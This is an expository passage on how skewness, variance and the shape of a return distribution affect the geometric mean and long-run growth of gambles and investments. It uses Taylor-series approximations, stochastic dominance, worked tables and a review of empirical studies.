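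Chiu (2010), in *Skewness Preference, Risk Taking and Expected Utility Maximisation*, warns that a truncated Taylor series can be a reasonable approximation only for small risks. This matters especially in betting, where economists have used such series to argue that punters accept poor odds on longshots (unlikely winners) for the sake of skewness. Cain and Peel (2004), in *Utility and the Skewness of Return in Gambling*, find that for some commonly used utility functions the expansion may be valid only for odds-on favourites, which are more likely to win than lose. The logarithm's series converges within the same boundary. A fair bet on an event with probability p returns 1/p for each dollar staked, so its average return is 1. The series around that average converges only for returns up to 2, so p must be at least one half.

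### When more skewness means more growth

For gambles with two outcomes, the ranking by skewness doesn't depend on any approximation. Ebert and Wiesen prove that exactly one two-outcome gamble has a given mean, standard deviation and skewness. The probability of its higher outcome is

p = ½ · [1 − S/√(4 + S²)],

and its outcomes are μ + σ√((1 − p)/p) and μ − σ√(p/(1 − p)). As S rises with μ and σ fixed, both outcomes move up, the higher one becomes rarer, and the geometric mean rises.

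To see why it always rises, it helps to compare how far the two gambles fall short of various targets. For a target t, let L(t) be the average squared shortfall below t, where any outcome above t counts as zero. If gambles A and B have the same mean and variance, the difference between their long-run growth rates is exactly

E[ln r_A] − E[ln r_B] = ∫ [L_B(t) − L_A(t)]/t³ dt,

where the integral runs from zero to the largest outcome of either gamble. The formula comes from expanding the logarithm around that largest outcome and keeping the exact remainder. The constant, linear and squared terms have the same average for both gambles, so they cancel. Applying the same steps to r³ instead of ln r gives the difference in third central moments:

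m₃(A) − m₃(B) = 3 ∫ [L_B(t) − L_A(t)] dt.

The two formulas add up the same differences, but the third moment weights every target equally, while growth weights a target t by 1/t³. For growth, a shortfall below 0.1 therefore counts 1,000 times as much as one below 1. If all the outcomes are close to the mean μ, 1/t³ is close to 1/μ³ throughout, and the growth difference is close to the one in the cubic approximation.

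Skewness and growth are certain to agree if A's average squared shortfall is no larger than B's for every target t. A then dominates B by third-order stochastic dominance. The usual definition integrates each gamble's distribution function (the probability of an outcome at or below t) twice, which gives exactly half the average squared shortfall, L(t). *Do investors dislike kurtosis?* (Haas, 2007) gives the relation between these repeated integrals and average shortfalls.

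Sakagami (1997), in *The Comparative Statics of Shifts in Risk*, credits Whitmore with introducing third-order dominance in 1970. Whitmore's theorem states that A dominates B if and only if everyone whose utility function is increasing and concave, with a third derivative that is never negative, prefers A or is indifferent. The logarithm meets all three conditions, so the dominant gamble never has the lower geometric mean. Whitmore was interested in the common assumption that people become less averse to a risk of fixed size as they get richer, which implies a non-negative third derivative. Vickson later proved that, when the means are equal, A also dominates B if everyone who fits this assumption prefers A.

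Two-outcome gambles with the same mean and variance always satisfy the dominance condition. If A is the more skewed gamble, B's distribution function minus A's is positive between the two lower outcomes, because B's lower outcome is below A's. The difference is negative from there to B's higher outcome and positive again up to A's higher outcome. Integrating it once gives a curve that is first positive and then negative, and that ends at zero because the means are equal. Integrating again gives a curve that rises from zero and falls back to zero because the variances are equal. This second curve is half of L_B(t) − L_A(t) and is never negative, so A dominates B and grows faster.

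The argument works for any pair of gambles, not only two-outcome ones, that have equal means and variances and whose distribution functions cross exactly twice. Chiu gives a general condition, called skewness comparability, under which anyone's preferences over a set of gambles depend only on their means, variances and third moments, and shows that all two-outcome gambles satisfy it. The condition extends older definitions from statistics. In van Zwet's 1964 definition, one distribution is more skewed than another if a convex transformation of the second produces the first, stretching the upper end more than the lower end. A concave transformation reduces skewness, and Chiu applies this to progressive taxes, which take a larger share of large gains.

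### Positive skewness with a chance of near-ruin

Dominance implies a larger third moment, but the converse is false. Chiu attributes a result of this form to Menezes and colleagues (1980), who defined an increase in downside risk as a change disliked by everyone whose utility function has a positive third derivative.

A fourth gamble multiplies wealth by 0.01 with probability 3.04%, by 3 with probability 1.51%, and by 1 otherwise. It has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.3, like the three gambles in the table above. Its skewness is +3.4, higher than any of theirs, and the cubic approximation gives it a geometric mean of 0.985. The exact value is 0.884, well below the symmetric gamble's 0.954.

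In 1,000 rounds, a gambler can expect about 15 triplings and 30 losses of 99%. Recovering from one such loss takes more than four triplings. The triplings add 0.017 per round to the long-run growth rate, and the losses subtract 0.140. In the third moment, however, the triplings far outweigh the losses, because cubing a deviation of +2 gives 8, while cubing −0.99 gives only −0.97. Skewness can therefore be strongly positive even when near-ruin is twice as likely as a large gain.

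The shortfall formulas show why the third moment and the growth rate rank the two gambles differently. The near-ruin gamble has a larger average squared shortfall than the symmetric gamble for targets up to 0.92, and a smaller one for targets between 0.93 and 3. The third moment weights all targets equally, so it is higher for the near-ruin gamble, which does better over the longer upper range. The growth rate gives most of the weight to low targets, so it is higher for the symmetric gamble. Neither gamble dominates the other, and their distribution functions cross three times.

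Adding more terms to the Taylor series doesn't fix the approximation, because a factor of 3 is more than twice the mean and the series diverges there. The estimated growth rate is −0.015 with three terms, −0.082 with four, +0.008 with five and −0.157 with six, while the true rate is −0.123.

Keeping the mean at 1, the standard deviation at 0.3 and the largest factor at 3, we can vary how bad the worst outcome is:

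| Smallest factor | Its probability | Probability of 3 | S | Exact geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.2% | 1.8% | +5.0 | 0.970 |
| 0.1 | 3.4% | 1.6% | +3.7 | 0.940 |
| 0.01 | 3.0% | 1.5% | +3.4 | 0.884 |
| 0.0001 | 3.0% | 1.5% | +3.3 | 0.771 |

Between the last two rows, the smallest factor becomes a hundred times smaller and the geometric mean falls by 0.113, but skewness hardly changes. As the smallest factor approaches zero, skewness approaches 3.33 while the geometric mean goes to zero. Losses of 99% and 99.99% are almost the same distance from the mean, so they have nearly the same effect on the moments. The geometric mean depends on the logarithms of the factors, which are −4.6 and −9.2 for these losses.

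Wealth can grow at very different rates even under gambles with the same mean, variance and third moment. The two-outcome gamble that shares these three moments with the near-ruin gamble multiplies wealth by 2.09 with probability 7% and by 0.918 otherwise. Its geometric mean is 0.972, compared with 0.884 for the near-ruin gamble. After about seven rounds, the typical fortune under the two-outcome gamble is twice that under the near-ruin gamble.

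Brockett and Kahane (1992), in *Risk, Return, Skewness and Preference*, make the objection in general form. They argue that if people can choose among arbitrary distributions, no assumed link between expected utility and preferences over moments is sound. A risk-averse investor may prefer the project with the lower positive skewness even if its mean is also lower and its variance higher. The result covers every utility function whose derivatives alternate in sign, as the logarithm's do, and it extends to moments beyond the third. Brockett and Kahane also show that distributions with the same moments can have extremely different certainty equivalents, the sure amounts a person would value as highly as the gambles. For log utility and one unit of starting wealth, the certainty equivalent is the geometric mean, so the geometric means 0.972 and 0.884 are an example.

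Such cases also arise outside gambles with a few isolated outcomes. Brockett and Garven (1998), in *A Reexamination of the Relationship Between Preferences and Moment Orderings*, build examples from continuous distributions with a single peak. For any commonly used utility function, they find two such distributions with equal means where the one with larger variance and lower positive skewness has the higher expected utility. They call the belief that a positive third derivative implies a preference for skewness "persistent folklore". They also object to the phrase "other things being equal", arguing that two distributions with all other central moments equal would be identical, so skewness cannot change alone. In the two-outcome family, for example, kurtosis is always S² + 1, so it changes whenever the size of the skewness does.

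Haas attributes the problem to averaging. A moment is one number computed over the whole range of outcomes, so distributions with very different shapes can have the same moment. People with a given utility function have preferences over shapes, and moments represent those preferences only when the distributions differ in a restricted way. Haas shows that comparing whole shapes does work for kurtosis among symmetric distributions, much as skewness comparability works for the third moment.

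A growth maximiser therefore needs to know more than the sign of the skewness, including the worst outcomes and their probabilities. Those are hard to learn from experience. Someone who watches the near-ruin gamble for 30 rounds has a 40% chance of seeing only rounds in which wealth stays the same or triples, and never the 99% loss.

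## Can a higher-variance option grow faster?

An option with higher variance and the same arithmetic mean can grow faster, but only if its distribution has a different shape. Scaling up a gamble's deviations from its mean always slows growth, whatever its skewness. With positive skewness, the cubic approximation wrongly shows growth rising once the standard deviation passes a certain size. When a higher-variance option does grow faster, its bad outcomes are usually milder than those of the lower-variance option.

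### The turning point of the cubic approximation

Appendix A of *Navigating Uncertainty* gives the argument for seeking variance. It uses the cubic approximation, which assumes fairly small deviations from the mean:

G ≈ μ − σ²/(2μ) + Sσ³/(3μ²).

If S is zero or negative, the right-hand side falls as σ rises, so less variance is always better. If S is positive, the last term works in the opposite direction. It grows with the cube of σ while the variance term grows only with the square, so it eventually wins. The slope with respect to σ is

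(σ/μ) · (Sσ/μ − 1),

which is negative up to σ = μ/S and positive beyond it. The appendix includes a graph of this curve for a mean of 1, with a dashed line marking a standard deviation above which more variance helps. Below the line, a small reduction in variance helps instead. The wording is cautious: more variance "might turn out to be beneficial in some scenarios". The paper's main results don't depend on the appendix, since they concern the chance that a mutant takes over a finite population.

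At σ = 1.5μ/S, soon after the turning point, the two correction terms cancel and the approximate geometric mean equals the arithmetic mean. For larger σ, it exceeds the arithmetic mean, which Jensen's inequality rules out.

We can test the argument on the right-skewed shape used earlier, in which the factor is 3σ above the mean one time in ten and σ/3 below it otherwise. Its skewness is 2.67. With a mean of 1, the cubic starts to rise at σ = 0.375 and exceeds 1 above σ = 0.5625.

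| σ | Factor with probability 10% | Factor otherwise | Cubic approximation | Exact geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.933 | 0.987 | 0.985 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 0.979 | 0.970 |
| 0.375 | 2.125 | 0.875 | 0.977 | 0.956 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.833 | 0.986 | 0.930 |
| 0.6 | 2.8 | 0.8 | 1.012 | 0.907 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.667 | 1.389 | 0.797 |

The exact geometric mean falls from each row to the next, as it must when the mean and shape stay the same. By the cubic estimate, moving from σ = 0.375 to σ = 0.6 would turn a 2.3% loss a round into 1.2% growth, but the typical loss would actually rise from 4.4% to 9.3% a round.

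### Why the cubic turns upwards

The approximation fails for large gains because the series for ln(1 + x), where x is the deviation as a fraction of the mean, converges only for growth factors up to twice the mean. At σ = 0.6 the rare gain is a factor of 2.8, so x = 1.8. The first three terms of the series are 1.8, −1.62 and 1.944, which add up to 2.124, while the true logarithm is 1.030. The cubic approximation therefore gives a 2.8-fold gain the logarithm of an 8.4-fold one. This outcome accounts for more than 99% of the error, because the estimate for the common factor of 0.8 is almost exact.

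Adding more terms to the series makes the estimate worse. The true long-run growth rate is −0.098. The series gives −0.180 with the variance term alone, +0.012 after adding the third moment, −0.251 after the fourth, +0.127 after the fifth and −0.440 after the sixth.

The same problem affects every gamble in the region where the cubic rises. Let D be the largest deviation above the mean. The cube of any deviation is at most D times its square, so averaging over all outcomes gives

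m₃ ≤ D · σ².

The inequality is strict because some outcomes of a varying gamble lie below the mean and have negative cubes. Dividing by σ² gives Sσ < D. Sσ equals μ at the turning point and is larger beyond it, so in both cases D is greater than μ and the largest growth factor is more than twice the mean. So wherever the cubic rises with variance, the series it comes from diverges for at least one outcome. For the right-skewed shape, convergence ends at σ = 0.333, before the turning point at 0.375.

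Taylor's theorem also gives the direction of the error. For any x above −1,

ln(1 + x) = x − x²/2 + x³/3 − x⁴/(4(1 + ξ)⁴),

where ξ is some number between 0 and x. The last term is never positive, so leaving it out can only raise the estimate. The cubic estimate of the long-run growth rate is therefore never too low, for any gamble whose factors are all positive.

Including the fourth moment removes the turning point altogether. Let K be the kurtosis, the average fourth power of the deviations divided by σ⁴. With a mean of 1, the growth rate to fourth order is −σ²/2 + Sσ³/3 − Kσ⁴/4, and its slope is

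−σ(1 − Sσ + Kσ²).

The bracket is positive for every σ because kurtosis, K, is never below S² + 1, so S² is always less than 4K. The fourth-order estimate therefore falls steadily as a gamble stretches, as the exact growth rate does. But the estimate can be far too low. At σ = 0.6 it is −0.251, while the exact rate is −0.098.

### Loistl's criticism of truncated series

Economists ran into this difficulty in the 1970s, when some began to use skewness in portfolio theory. Jondeau and Rockinger (2006), in *Optimal Portfolio Allocation under Higher Moments*, credit Loistl (1976) and Lhabitant (1998) with working out when the Taylor series converges to expected utility. The series converges at every level of wealth for exponential utility, but for power utility, which is closely related to log utility, it converges only when final wealth is between zero and twice its mean. Jondeau and Rockinger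 think this range is probably wide enough for shares and bonds when investors can't sell short, but may be too narrow for options because of their leverage.

Hassett, Sears and Trennepohl (1982), in *Asset Preference and the Measurement of Expected Utility*, describe such a case. They take 1.2 as a realistic average growth factor for an option held for six months. The series for the logarithm then diverges above 2.4, but an option can easily return five times its price. They also point out that truncating the series replaces the investor's utility function with another one. If the series stops at the variance term, the new function peaks at 2.4, so further gains appear to make the investor worse off. If it also includes the third moment, the function curves upwards above a certain point, and the investor appears to enjoy risk there. Hassett and colleagues put that point at 1.6, but the second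 derivative changes sign at 1.8, 1.5 times the mean.

The main example has five securities. Each year exactly one of them, chosen at random, returns 5.2 times the money invested, and the other four return 0.2 times. Each security has a mean of 1.2, a variance of 4 and a third central moment of 12. An investor who divides the money equally among all five is certain to get back 1.2 times the amount invested each year. The table gives the long-run growth rate for equal holdings of one to five securities.

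| Securities held | Variance | Exact growth rate | Estimate from mean and variance | Cubic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −0.958 | −1.207 | +1.108 |
| 2 | 1.5 | −0.568 | −0.339 | −0.194 |
| 3 | 0.67 | −0.269 | −0.049 | −0.092 |
| 4 | 0.25 | −0.025 | +0.096 | +0.059 |
| 5 | 0 | +0.182 | +0.182 | +0.182 |

The cubic approximation ranks the single security first, although it has the lowest growth rate. The estimate from mean and variance is inaccurate but puts the portfolios in the right order. (For three securities, the paper prints an exact value of −0.296, but its returns give −0.269.) Hassett and colleagues were answering Conine and Tamarkin, who used cubic approximations in 1981 to argue that investors who like skewness may do best to hold only a few securities. In this example, a growth maximiser who followed that advice would lose everything in the long run.

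According to Hassett and colleagues, Loistl concluded that an estimate from mean and variance is poor, but still more accurate than one with any number of extra terms. The right-skewed gamble with σ = 0.6 fits that description. The error in its estimated growth rate is 0.082 with the variance term alone, 0.110 with the third moment added, 0.153 with the fourth and 0.225 with the fifth. Hassett and colleagues object that Loistl's results come from returns outside the range where the series converges. They say extra terms improve the approximation inside that range.

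That is true if enough terms are added, but a single extra term can make the estimate worse. Jondeau and Rockinger credit Hlawitschka (1994) with examples of this. Suppose a gamble multiplies wealth by 0.2 with probability 9%, by 1.9 with probability 8%, and by 1 otherwise. Its mean is 1, the series converges for every factor, and the true growth rate is −0.094. The variance term alone gives −0.061. The third moment is slightly positive, so including it moves the estimate away from the true rate, to −0.057. Adding the fourth moment gives −0.079. Jondeau and Rockinger cite arguments that a fourth moment will generally improve the estimate, as it does here.

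The series for the expected logarithm diverges in some common models. Fahrenwaldt and Sun (2020) prove in *Expected utility approximation and portfolio optimisation* that a higher-order polynomial doesn't necessarily approximate expected utility better. They study power utility in a Merton market, where an investor trades continuously and asset prices follow a random path. In that model, an investor who keeps a constant share of wealth in each asset ends up with lognormal wealth, meaning that its logarithm is normally distributed. A lognormal factor has no upper limit, and its higher moments grow so fast that the series diverges however small the variance is. The first few terms can still be accurate when the variance is small.

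Here the exact answer is simple. A lognormal growth factor with mean μ and standard deviation σ has a geometric mean of

G = μ/√(1 + σ²/μ²).

For a lognormal distribution with a fixed mean, G falls as σ rises, even though the distribution also becomes more right-skewed. With a mean of 1, the cubic approximation starts rising at σ = 0.47 and exceeds the arithmetic mean beyond σ = 0.66. So the false reversal also appears in a model commonly used in finance.

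### Higher variance with a different shape

A gamble that multiplies wealth by 0.5 or 1.5 with equal chance has a mean of 1, a variance of 0.25 and a geometric mean of 0.866. The right-skewed gamble with σ = 0.6 multiplies wealth by 2.8 with probability 10% and by 0.8 otherwise. Its mean is also 1 and its variance is higher, at 0.36, but its geometric mean is 0.907. Both geometric means are calculated exactly, so the higher-variance gamble does have the higher long-run growth rate.

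Both gambles lose money in the long run, but the comparison doesn't depend on that. Multiplying every factor by 1.2 multiplies both geometric means by 1.2. The even-chance gamble then has factors of 0.6 and 1.8 and a geometric mean of 1.039, so the typical fortune doubles about every 18 rounds. The skewed gamble has factors of 3.36 and 0.96 and a geometric mean of 1.088, so the typical fortune doubles about every 8 rounds.

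The higher-variance gamble grows faster because the change of shape raises growth by more than the extra variance lowers it. Changing the shape of the even-chance gamble while keeping σ at 0.5 gives one that multiplies wealth by 2.5 with probability 10% and by 0.833 otherwise, which raises the geometric mean from 0.866 to 0.930. Stretching this new gamble to σ = 0.6 gives the higher-variance gamble and lowers the geometric mean to 0.907.

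Any comparison between two gambles with the same mean and different variances can be split into two steps. The first gives the lower-variance gamble the shape of the other one, keeping its mean and variance fixed. The second stretches it around the mean until its variance matches the other gamble's. Stretching always lowers growth, so the higher-variance gamble can grow faster only if the change of shape raises growth by more than the stretching lowers it. A growth maximiser who could choose the right-skewed shape at any standard deviation would choose the smallest standard deviation available.

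The higher-variance option can grow faster even with a lower mean. If the large factor is 2.6 instead of 2.8, the skewed gamble has a mean of 0.98 and a variance of 0.29. Its geometric mean is 0.900, still well above the even-chance gamble's 0.866. *Navigating Uncertainty* calls a strategy variance-prone if it raises variance without raising the mean, so choosing the skewed gamble here is variance-prone. The skewed gamble has the higher variance until the large factor falls to 2.47, where its mean is 0.967 and its geometric mean is 0.895.

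The skewed gamble grows faster mainly because its worst outcome is milder. A bad round halves wealth in the even-chance gamble but reduces it by a fifth in the skewed one. Wealth must double to recover from a halving, but needs to grow by only a quarter to recover from a loss of a fifth. The skewed gamble has bad rounds nine times in ten instead of five, but each lowers the logarithm of wealth by 0.223 instead of 0.693.

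Continuous distributions can show the same reversal. A growth factor spread evenly between 0.134 and 1.866 has a mean of 1, a variance of 0.25 and a geometric mean of 0.842. A lognormal factor with the same mean and a higher variance of 0.36 has a geometric mean of 0.857, and its geometric mean stays higher until its variance reaches about 0.41. The lognormal factor grows faster because it produces very deep losses less often. It leaves less than a quarter of the money in 1.3% of rounds, compared with 6.7% for the even distribution.

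Rothschild and Stiglitz discuss James Tobin's conjecture that mean and variance might be enough to rank distributions within a suitably restricted class. They reply that his proof covers only distributions of the same shape, and that it isn't enough for two parameters to identify each member of a family. They construct a two-parameter family in which raising the variance at a fixed mean makes some people with concave utility better off. The lognormal family also has two parameters and a shape that changes with σ, yet ranking it by variance happens to give the right order for growth. Whether variance ranks a family correctly therefore depends on how the family's shape changes.

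### A rough condition at equal means

We can use the cubic approximation to estimate when a change of shape is worth its extra variance. Suppose gambles A and B have the same mean μ, and B has the higher variance. Subtracting their approximate geometric means gives

G(B) − G(A) ≈ [m₃(B) − m₃(A)]/(3μ²) − [σ²(B) − σ²(A)]/(2μ).

For two options with the same mean μ, the third-order approximation predicts that the one with higher variance grows faster if its third central moment (m₃) is higher by more than 1.5μ times the difference in variance. Moving from the even-chance gamble to the skewed one raises m₃ from 0 to 0.576 and variance by 0.11. With μ = 1, the threshold is 1.5 × 0.11 = 0.165, so the approximation correctly predicts that the skewed gamble grows faster. But it predicts a gap of 0.137 in the geometric mean, while the true gap is only 0.041, because the factor of 2.8 is outside the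 range where the series converges.

Smaller gambles make a fairer test. Option A multiplies wealth by 0.8 or 1.2 with equal chance, so its variance is 0.04 and its geometric mean is 0.9798. Option B has the right-skewed shape and a mean of 1. No factor in the table is above 1.81, so the series converges in every row.

| σ of B | Rise in m₃ | 1.5 × rise in variance | Predicted winner | Exact geometric mean of B | Actual winner |
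|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.21 | 0.025 | 0.006 | B | 0.9837 | B |
| 0.22 | 0.028 | 0.013 | B | 0.9823 | B |
| 0.25 | 0.042 | 0.034 | B | 0.9779 | A |
| 0.27 | 0.052 | 0.049 | B | 0.9748 | A |

The first two rows are real reversals, and the approximation is reasonably accurate for them, so reversals don't depend on extreme gains. In the last two rows, B satisfies the condition but grows more slowly than A. Under the condition, B would keep its advantage until its standard deviation reached 0.284, where its variance is about twice A's. B actually loses its advantage at 0.237, where its variance is only about 40% higher than A's. The limit from the condition is too high because the condition leaves out the fourth moment, which lowers growth and is larger for B.

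A stricter version of the condition can guarantee a reversal. The cubic estimate of a growth rate is never too low, so A's growth rate is at most its cubic estimate. B's growth rate is lower than its own cubic estimate by at most m₄/(4a⁴), where m₄ is the average fourth power of B's deviations and a is B's smallest factor. This follows from the remainder in Taylor's theorem, because the number in its denominator can't be smaller than a. So B certainly grows faster if

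[m₃(B) − m₃(A)]/(3μ³) − [σ²(B) − σ²(A)]/(2μ²) > m₄(B)/(4a⁴).

At σ = 0.21 the left-hand side is 0.0062 and the right-hand side is 0.0053, so the reversal is guaranteed. At σ = 0.22 the two sides are 0.0053 and 0.0064, so the test is inconclusive, although B does grow faster. As *a* approaches zero, the right-hand side becomes very large, so a gamble with a chance of near-ruin can never pass the test.

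A higher-variance option can also grow faster when the rough condition predicts that it won't. The near-ruin gamble described earlier, with its occasional losses of 99%, has a mean of 1, a standard deviation of 0.3, positive skewness and a geometric mean of 0.884. An even-chance gamble between 0.6 and 1.4 has the same mean, a standard deviation of 0.4 and no skewness. Its geometric mean is higher, at 0.917, although the condition predicts slower growth because its variance is higher and its third moment lower.

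A gamble can have a higher mean, lower variance and higher skewness than another and still have a lower geometric mean. Brockett and Kahane proved the corresponding result for risk-averse investors, and we can build an example for growth. A gamble that multiplies wealth by 2 with probability 10% and by 0.86 otherwise has a mean of 0.974, a variance of 0.117 and a skewness of 2.67. The near-ruin gamble has a mean of 1, a variance of 0.09 and a skewness of 3.4, but its geometric mean is 0.884, compared with 0.936 for the other gamble. The cubic approximation ranks them in the wrong order, giving 0.985 for the near-ruin gamble and 0.951 for the other.

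Comparing gambles with the same skewness, as the graph in *Navigating Uncertainty* does, doesn't help either. The near-ruin gamble has the same mean and skewness as a two-outcome gamble with factors of 2.46 (probability 7%) and 0.89. The two-outcome gamble has a higher standard deviation (0.4 against 0.3) and a higher geometric mean (0.956 against 0.884). So a higher-variance gamble can have a higher geometric mean at a fixed skewness, but not for the reason in the appendix. The cubic also puts the two-outcome gamble ahead, at 0.992 against 0.985, but only because at this skewness the curve rises once σ is above about 0.3. Stretching the two-outcome gamble from σ = 0.3 to σ = 0.4 lowers its actual geometric mean from 0.972 to 0.956. It beats the near-ruin gamble because it has no 99% loss, a difference in shape that skewness doesn't measure.

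### How far growth can vary at a fixed mean and variance

The economist Karl Borch was an early critic of ranking investments by mean and variance alone. Johnstone and Lindley (2013), in *Mean–Variance and Expected Utility*, illustrate his argument with two lottery tickets. Each has a 50% chance of losing 5; otherwise ticket A pays 25 and ticket B pays 45. B's variance is 625 and A's is 225, but everyone prefers B because it is never worse and sometimes better. Borch's formulas give such a pair for almost any two combinations of mean and standard deviation in which both differ.

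Borch concluded that nobody could be indifferent between two such combinations of mean and variance. Johnstone and Lindley find this too strong and think the argument shows only that nobody can be indifferent between every pair of assets with those means and variances, because in some pairs one asset is plainly better.

Borch's formulas also work for growth factors. For a mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 0.3, and a mean of 1.01 with a standard deviation of 0.6, they give two gambles that both multiply wealth by 0.99 in all but about 0.11% of rounds. In the remaining rounds, the first multiplies wealth by 10 and the second by 19.01. The second gamble has twice the standard deviation, but it must grow faster because it does at least as well in every round and better in some. The half-variance rule estimates the long-run growth factor per round as 0.955 for the first gamble and 0.832 for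 the second, while the exact values are 0.9925 and 0.9933.

If two gambles have the same mean, one can't do at least as well as the other in every round and better in some. Even with the mean and variance fixed, the geometric mean can take almost any value. Two-outcome gambles show this, because any probability p of the higher factor can give the same mean and variance as long as the lower factor stays positive. The gambles in the table all have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5.

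| Probability of higher factor | Higher factor | Lower factor | S | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 51.0 | 0.995 | +100 | 0.995 |
| 1% | 5.97 | 0.950 | +9.8 | 0.967 |
| 10% | 2.5 | 0.833 | +2.67 | 0.930 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.866 |
| 79% | 1.258 | 0.030 | −1.42 | 0.575 |
| 79.9% | 1.251 | 0.003 | −1.49 | 0.375 |

When p is 80%, the lower factor is zero, so the geometric mean, G, is also zero. As p falls towards zero, the lower factor approaches the arithmetic mean. The higher factor grows without limit, but its logarithm grows so slowly that p times the logarithm approaches zero. G therefore approaches the arithmetic mean without reaching it. Because G changes continuously with p, it takes every value between zero and the arithmetic mean.

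In the top row, the gambler loses 0.5% in nearly every round, and these losses determine growth. The 51-fold gain occurs about once in 10,000 rounds and adds only 0.0004 per round to the growth rate, but it accounts for nearly all the variance because squaring a deviation of 50 gives 2,500.

This holds for any standard deviation, large or small. Suppose a gamble multiplies wealth by about 10,001 once in a million rounds and by 0.99 otherwise. Its mean is 1, its variance is 100 and its geometric mean is 0.990. That is higher than the 0.980 of the gamble between 0.8 and 1.2, whose variance is 2,500 times smaller. A gamble that multiplies wealth by zero once in 10,001 rounds on average, and by 1.0001 otherwise, has a mean of 1 and a variance of only 0.0001, but its geometric mean is zero. An even-chance gamble between 0.99 and 1.01 has the same mean and variance, but its geometric mean is 0.99995.

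Both extremes need outcomes that are either very large or close to zero. If we know that every factor lies within a narrow range, the Cartwright–Field bounds rule out both extremes, and a large enough difference in variance determines which option grows faster. Without such limits, a growth maximiser can conclude from the mean and variance only that the geometric mean is below the arithmetic mean.

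## How well do mean and variance predict growth in real data?

Most investments don't have the rare 99% losses or rare 50-fold gains that can make mean and variance badly misleading. Since the 1950s, economists have compared the actual compound growth of shares, funds and national markets with estimates based on mean and variance alone. The estimates are close for diversified portfolios, especially over short periods, but much worse for single shares held for a year, single options and portfolios bought with a lot of borrowed money.

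Growth estimates that are too low by the same amount for every investment still rank the investments correctly, but even very accurate estimates can rank two investments wrongly if their growth rates differ by less than the estimation error.

### Latané's formula and the early tests

The economist Henry Latané arrived at the geometric mean independently of Kelly. His doctoral thesis, *Rational Decision Making in Portfolio Management* (1957), describes a gambler who must bet everything on either a blue or a green ticket at each toss of a fair coin. A blue ticket multiplies the money by 2.25 on heads and 0.5 on tails, and a green one by 1.75 and 0.75. Blue has the higher arithmetic mean (1.375 against 1.25), but green has the higher geometric mean (1.146 against 1.061). After 100 tosses, blue is ahead only if at least 62 land heads, which has a probability of about 1%. Latané developed the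 argument into a rule for investors in *Criteria for Choice Among Risky Ventures* (1959).

The approximation that economists usually credit to Latané is

G ≈ √(μ² − σ²).

The estimate √(mean² − variance) gives the exact geometric mean for two equally likely factors, such as those of the blue and green tickets. For other distributions it is an approximation, and it always gives a slightly lower figure than the half-variance rule.

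In *Geometric Mean Approximations of Individual Security and Portfolio Performance* (1969), William Young and Robert Trent tested approximations of the geometric mean on monthly and annual returns for individual shares and portfolios. They found that mean and variance gave quite accurate estimates, even though several of the distributions were far from normal.

Jean and Helms (1983), in *Geometric Mean Approximations*, used a series whose moments measure deviations from a point other than the mean. They found it more accurate than both Latané's formula and Young and Trent's approximations. Moving the starting point can help because the logarithm's series converges for factors up to twice that point. For the gamble that multiplies wealth by 2.8 with probability 10% and by 0.8 otherwise, the true growth rate is −0.098. The series around the gamble's mean of 1 swings more and more widely as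 terms are added. The series around 2 gives −0.040 after three terms, −0.069 after four, −0.083 after five and −0.090 after six.

### Why diversification and short periods help

A mean–variance estimate replaces the logarithm with a quadratic, so it is accurate when returns (growth factors minus 1) stay in the range where the two are close. The table compares the logarithm with this quadratic, the first two terms of its series, for a mean return of zero.

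| Return | Exact logarithm | Two-term estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| −90% | −2.303 | −1.305 | +0.998 |
| −50% | −0.693 | −0.625 | +0.068 |
| −30% | −0.357 | −0.345 | +0.012 |
| −10% | −0.105 | −0.105 | +0.0004 |
| +10% | 0.095 | 0.095 | −0.0003 |
| +40% | 0.336 | 0.320 | −0.016 |
| +100% | 0.693 | 0.500 | −0.193 |

Kritzman (2014) reviews *Risk-Return Analysis*, a book by Harry Markowitz, who founded mean–variance portfolio theory, and Kenneth Blay. According to the review, mean and variance give a good approximation to power utility, including log utility, for returns between −30% and +40%. Errors in that range are small, and those for gains and losses partly cancel.

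US shares had a monthly standard deviation of 4.4% between 1969 and 2008, so a monthly loss of 30% would have been about seven standard deviations below the mean. For a single share with an annual standard deviation of 40%, an ordinary bad year falls outside the range. Skewness also matters less over short periods, because the ratio of its effect to the variance term is proportional to σ, which is smaller over short periods. With S = 1 and a mean near 1, the effect is about 3% of the variance term when σ is 0.05, but 27% when σ is 0.4.

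Diversification works in the same way. If an investor divides money equally among n independent investments with the same distribution, both σ and S fall by a factor of √n, so the relative effect of skewness falls by a factor of n. Shares tend to rise and fall together, so the improvement is smaller in practice.

In 1979, Haim Levy and Markowitz tested how well mean and variance predict expected log utility, treating past returns as the true distribution. Markowitz (2012), in *Topics in Applied Investment Management*, reports the correlations between expected log utility and its mean–variance estimate. The correlation was 0.997 for the annual returns of 149 investment funds, but only 0.880 for those of 97 single shares. For the shares, it rose to 0.995 with monthly returns, and to 0.998 with annual returns when they were combined into 19 random portfolios of five or six shares.

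The logarithm is also fairly easy to approximate. By contrast, the correlation across the funds was only 0.447 for one extremely risk-averse utility function. Someone with that function would prefer a certain 10% return to an even chance of no gain or an arbitrarily large one.

### The size of the errors

Estrada (2010), in *Geometric Mean Maximization*, measured how far estimated growth rates were from the true ones, which a correlation doesn't show. The data were monthly returns on 48 national stock markets and five broad asset classes, from 1969 at the earliest to June 2008. The mean–variance formula was μ · exp(−σ²/(2μ²)). One further version added the third moment, and another added both the third and fourth. The table gives errors in percentage points per month.

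| Data | Mean and variance | With third moment | With fourth moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 developed markets, average error | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| 26 emerging markets, average error | 0.026 | 0.030 | 0.013 |
| 5 asset classes, average error | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| Largest error, emerging markets | 0.136 | 0.125 | 0.110 |

Estrada concludes that higher moments add almost nothing to the mean–variance estimate. Its errors are negligible for developed markets, but the largest, for Poland, adds up to about 1.6 percentage points a year. With only the third moment added, the estimate was too high for 40 of the 48 countries, as Taylor's theorem predicts, and within 0.007 points of the true figure for the other eight. For Argentina, the mean–variance estimate was 0.128 points too low, and including skewness made it 0.123 points too high.

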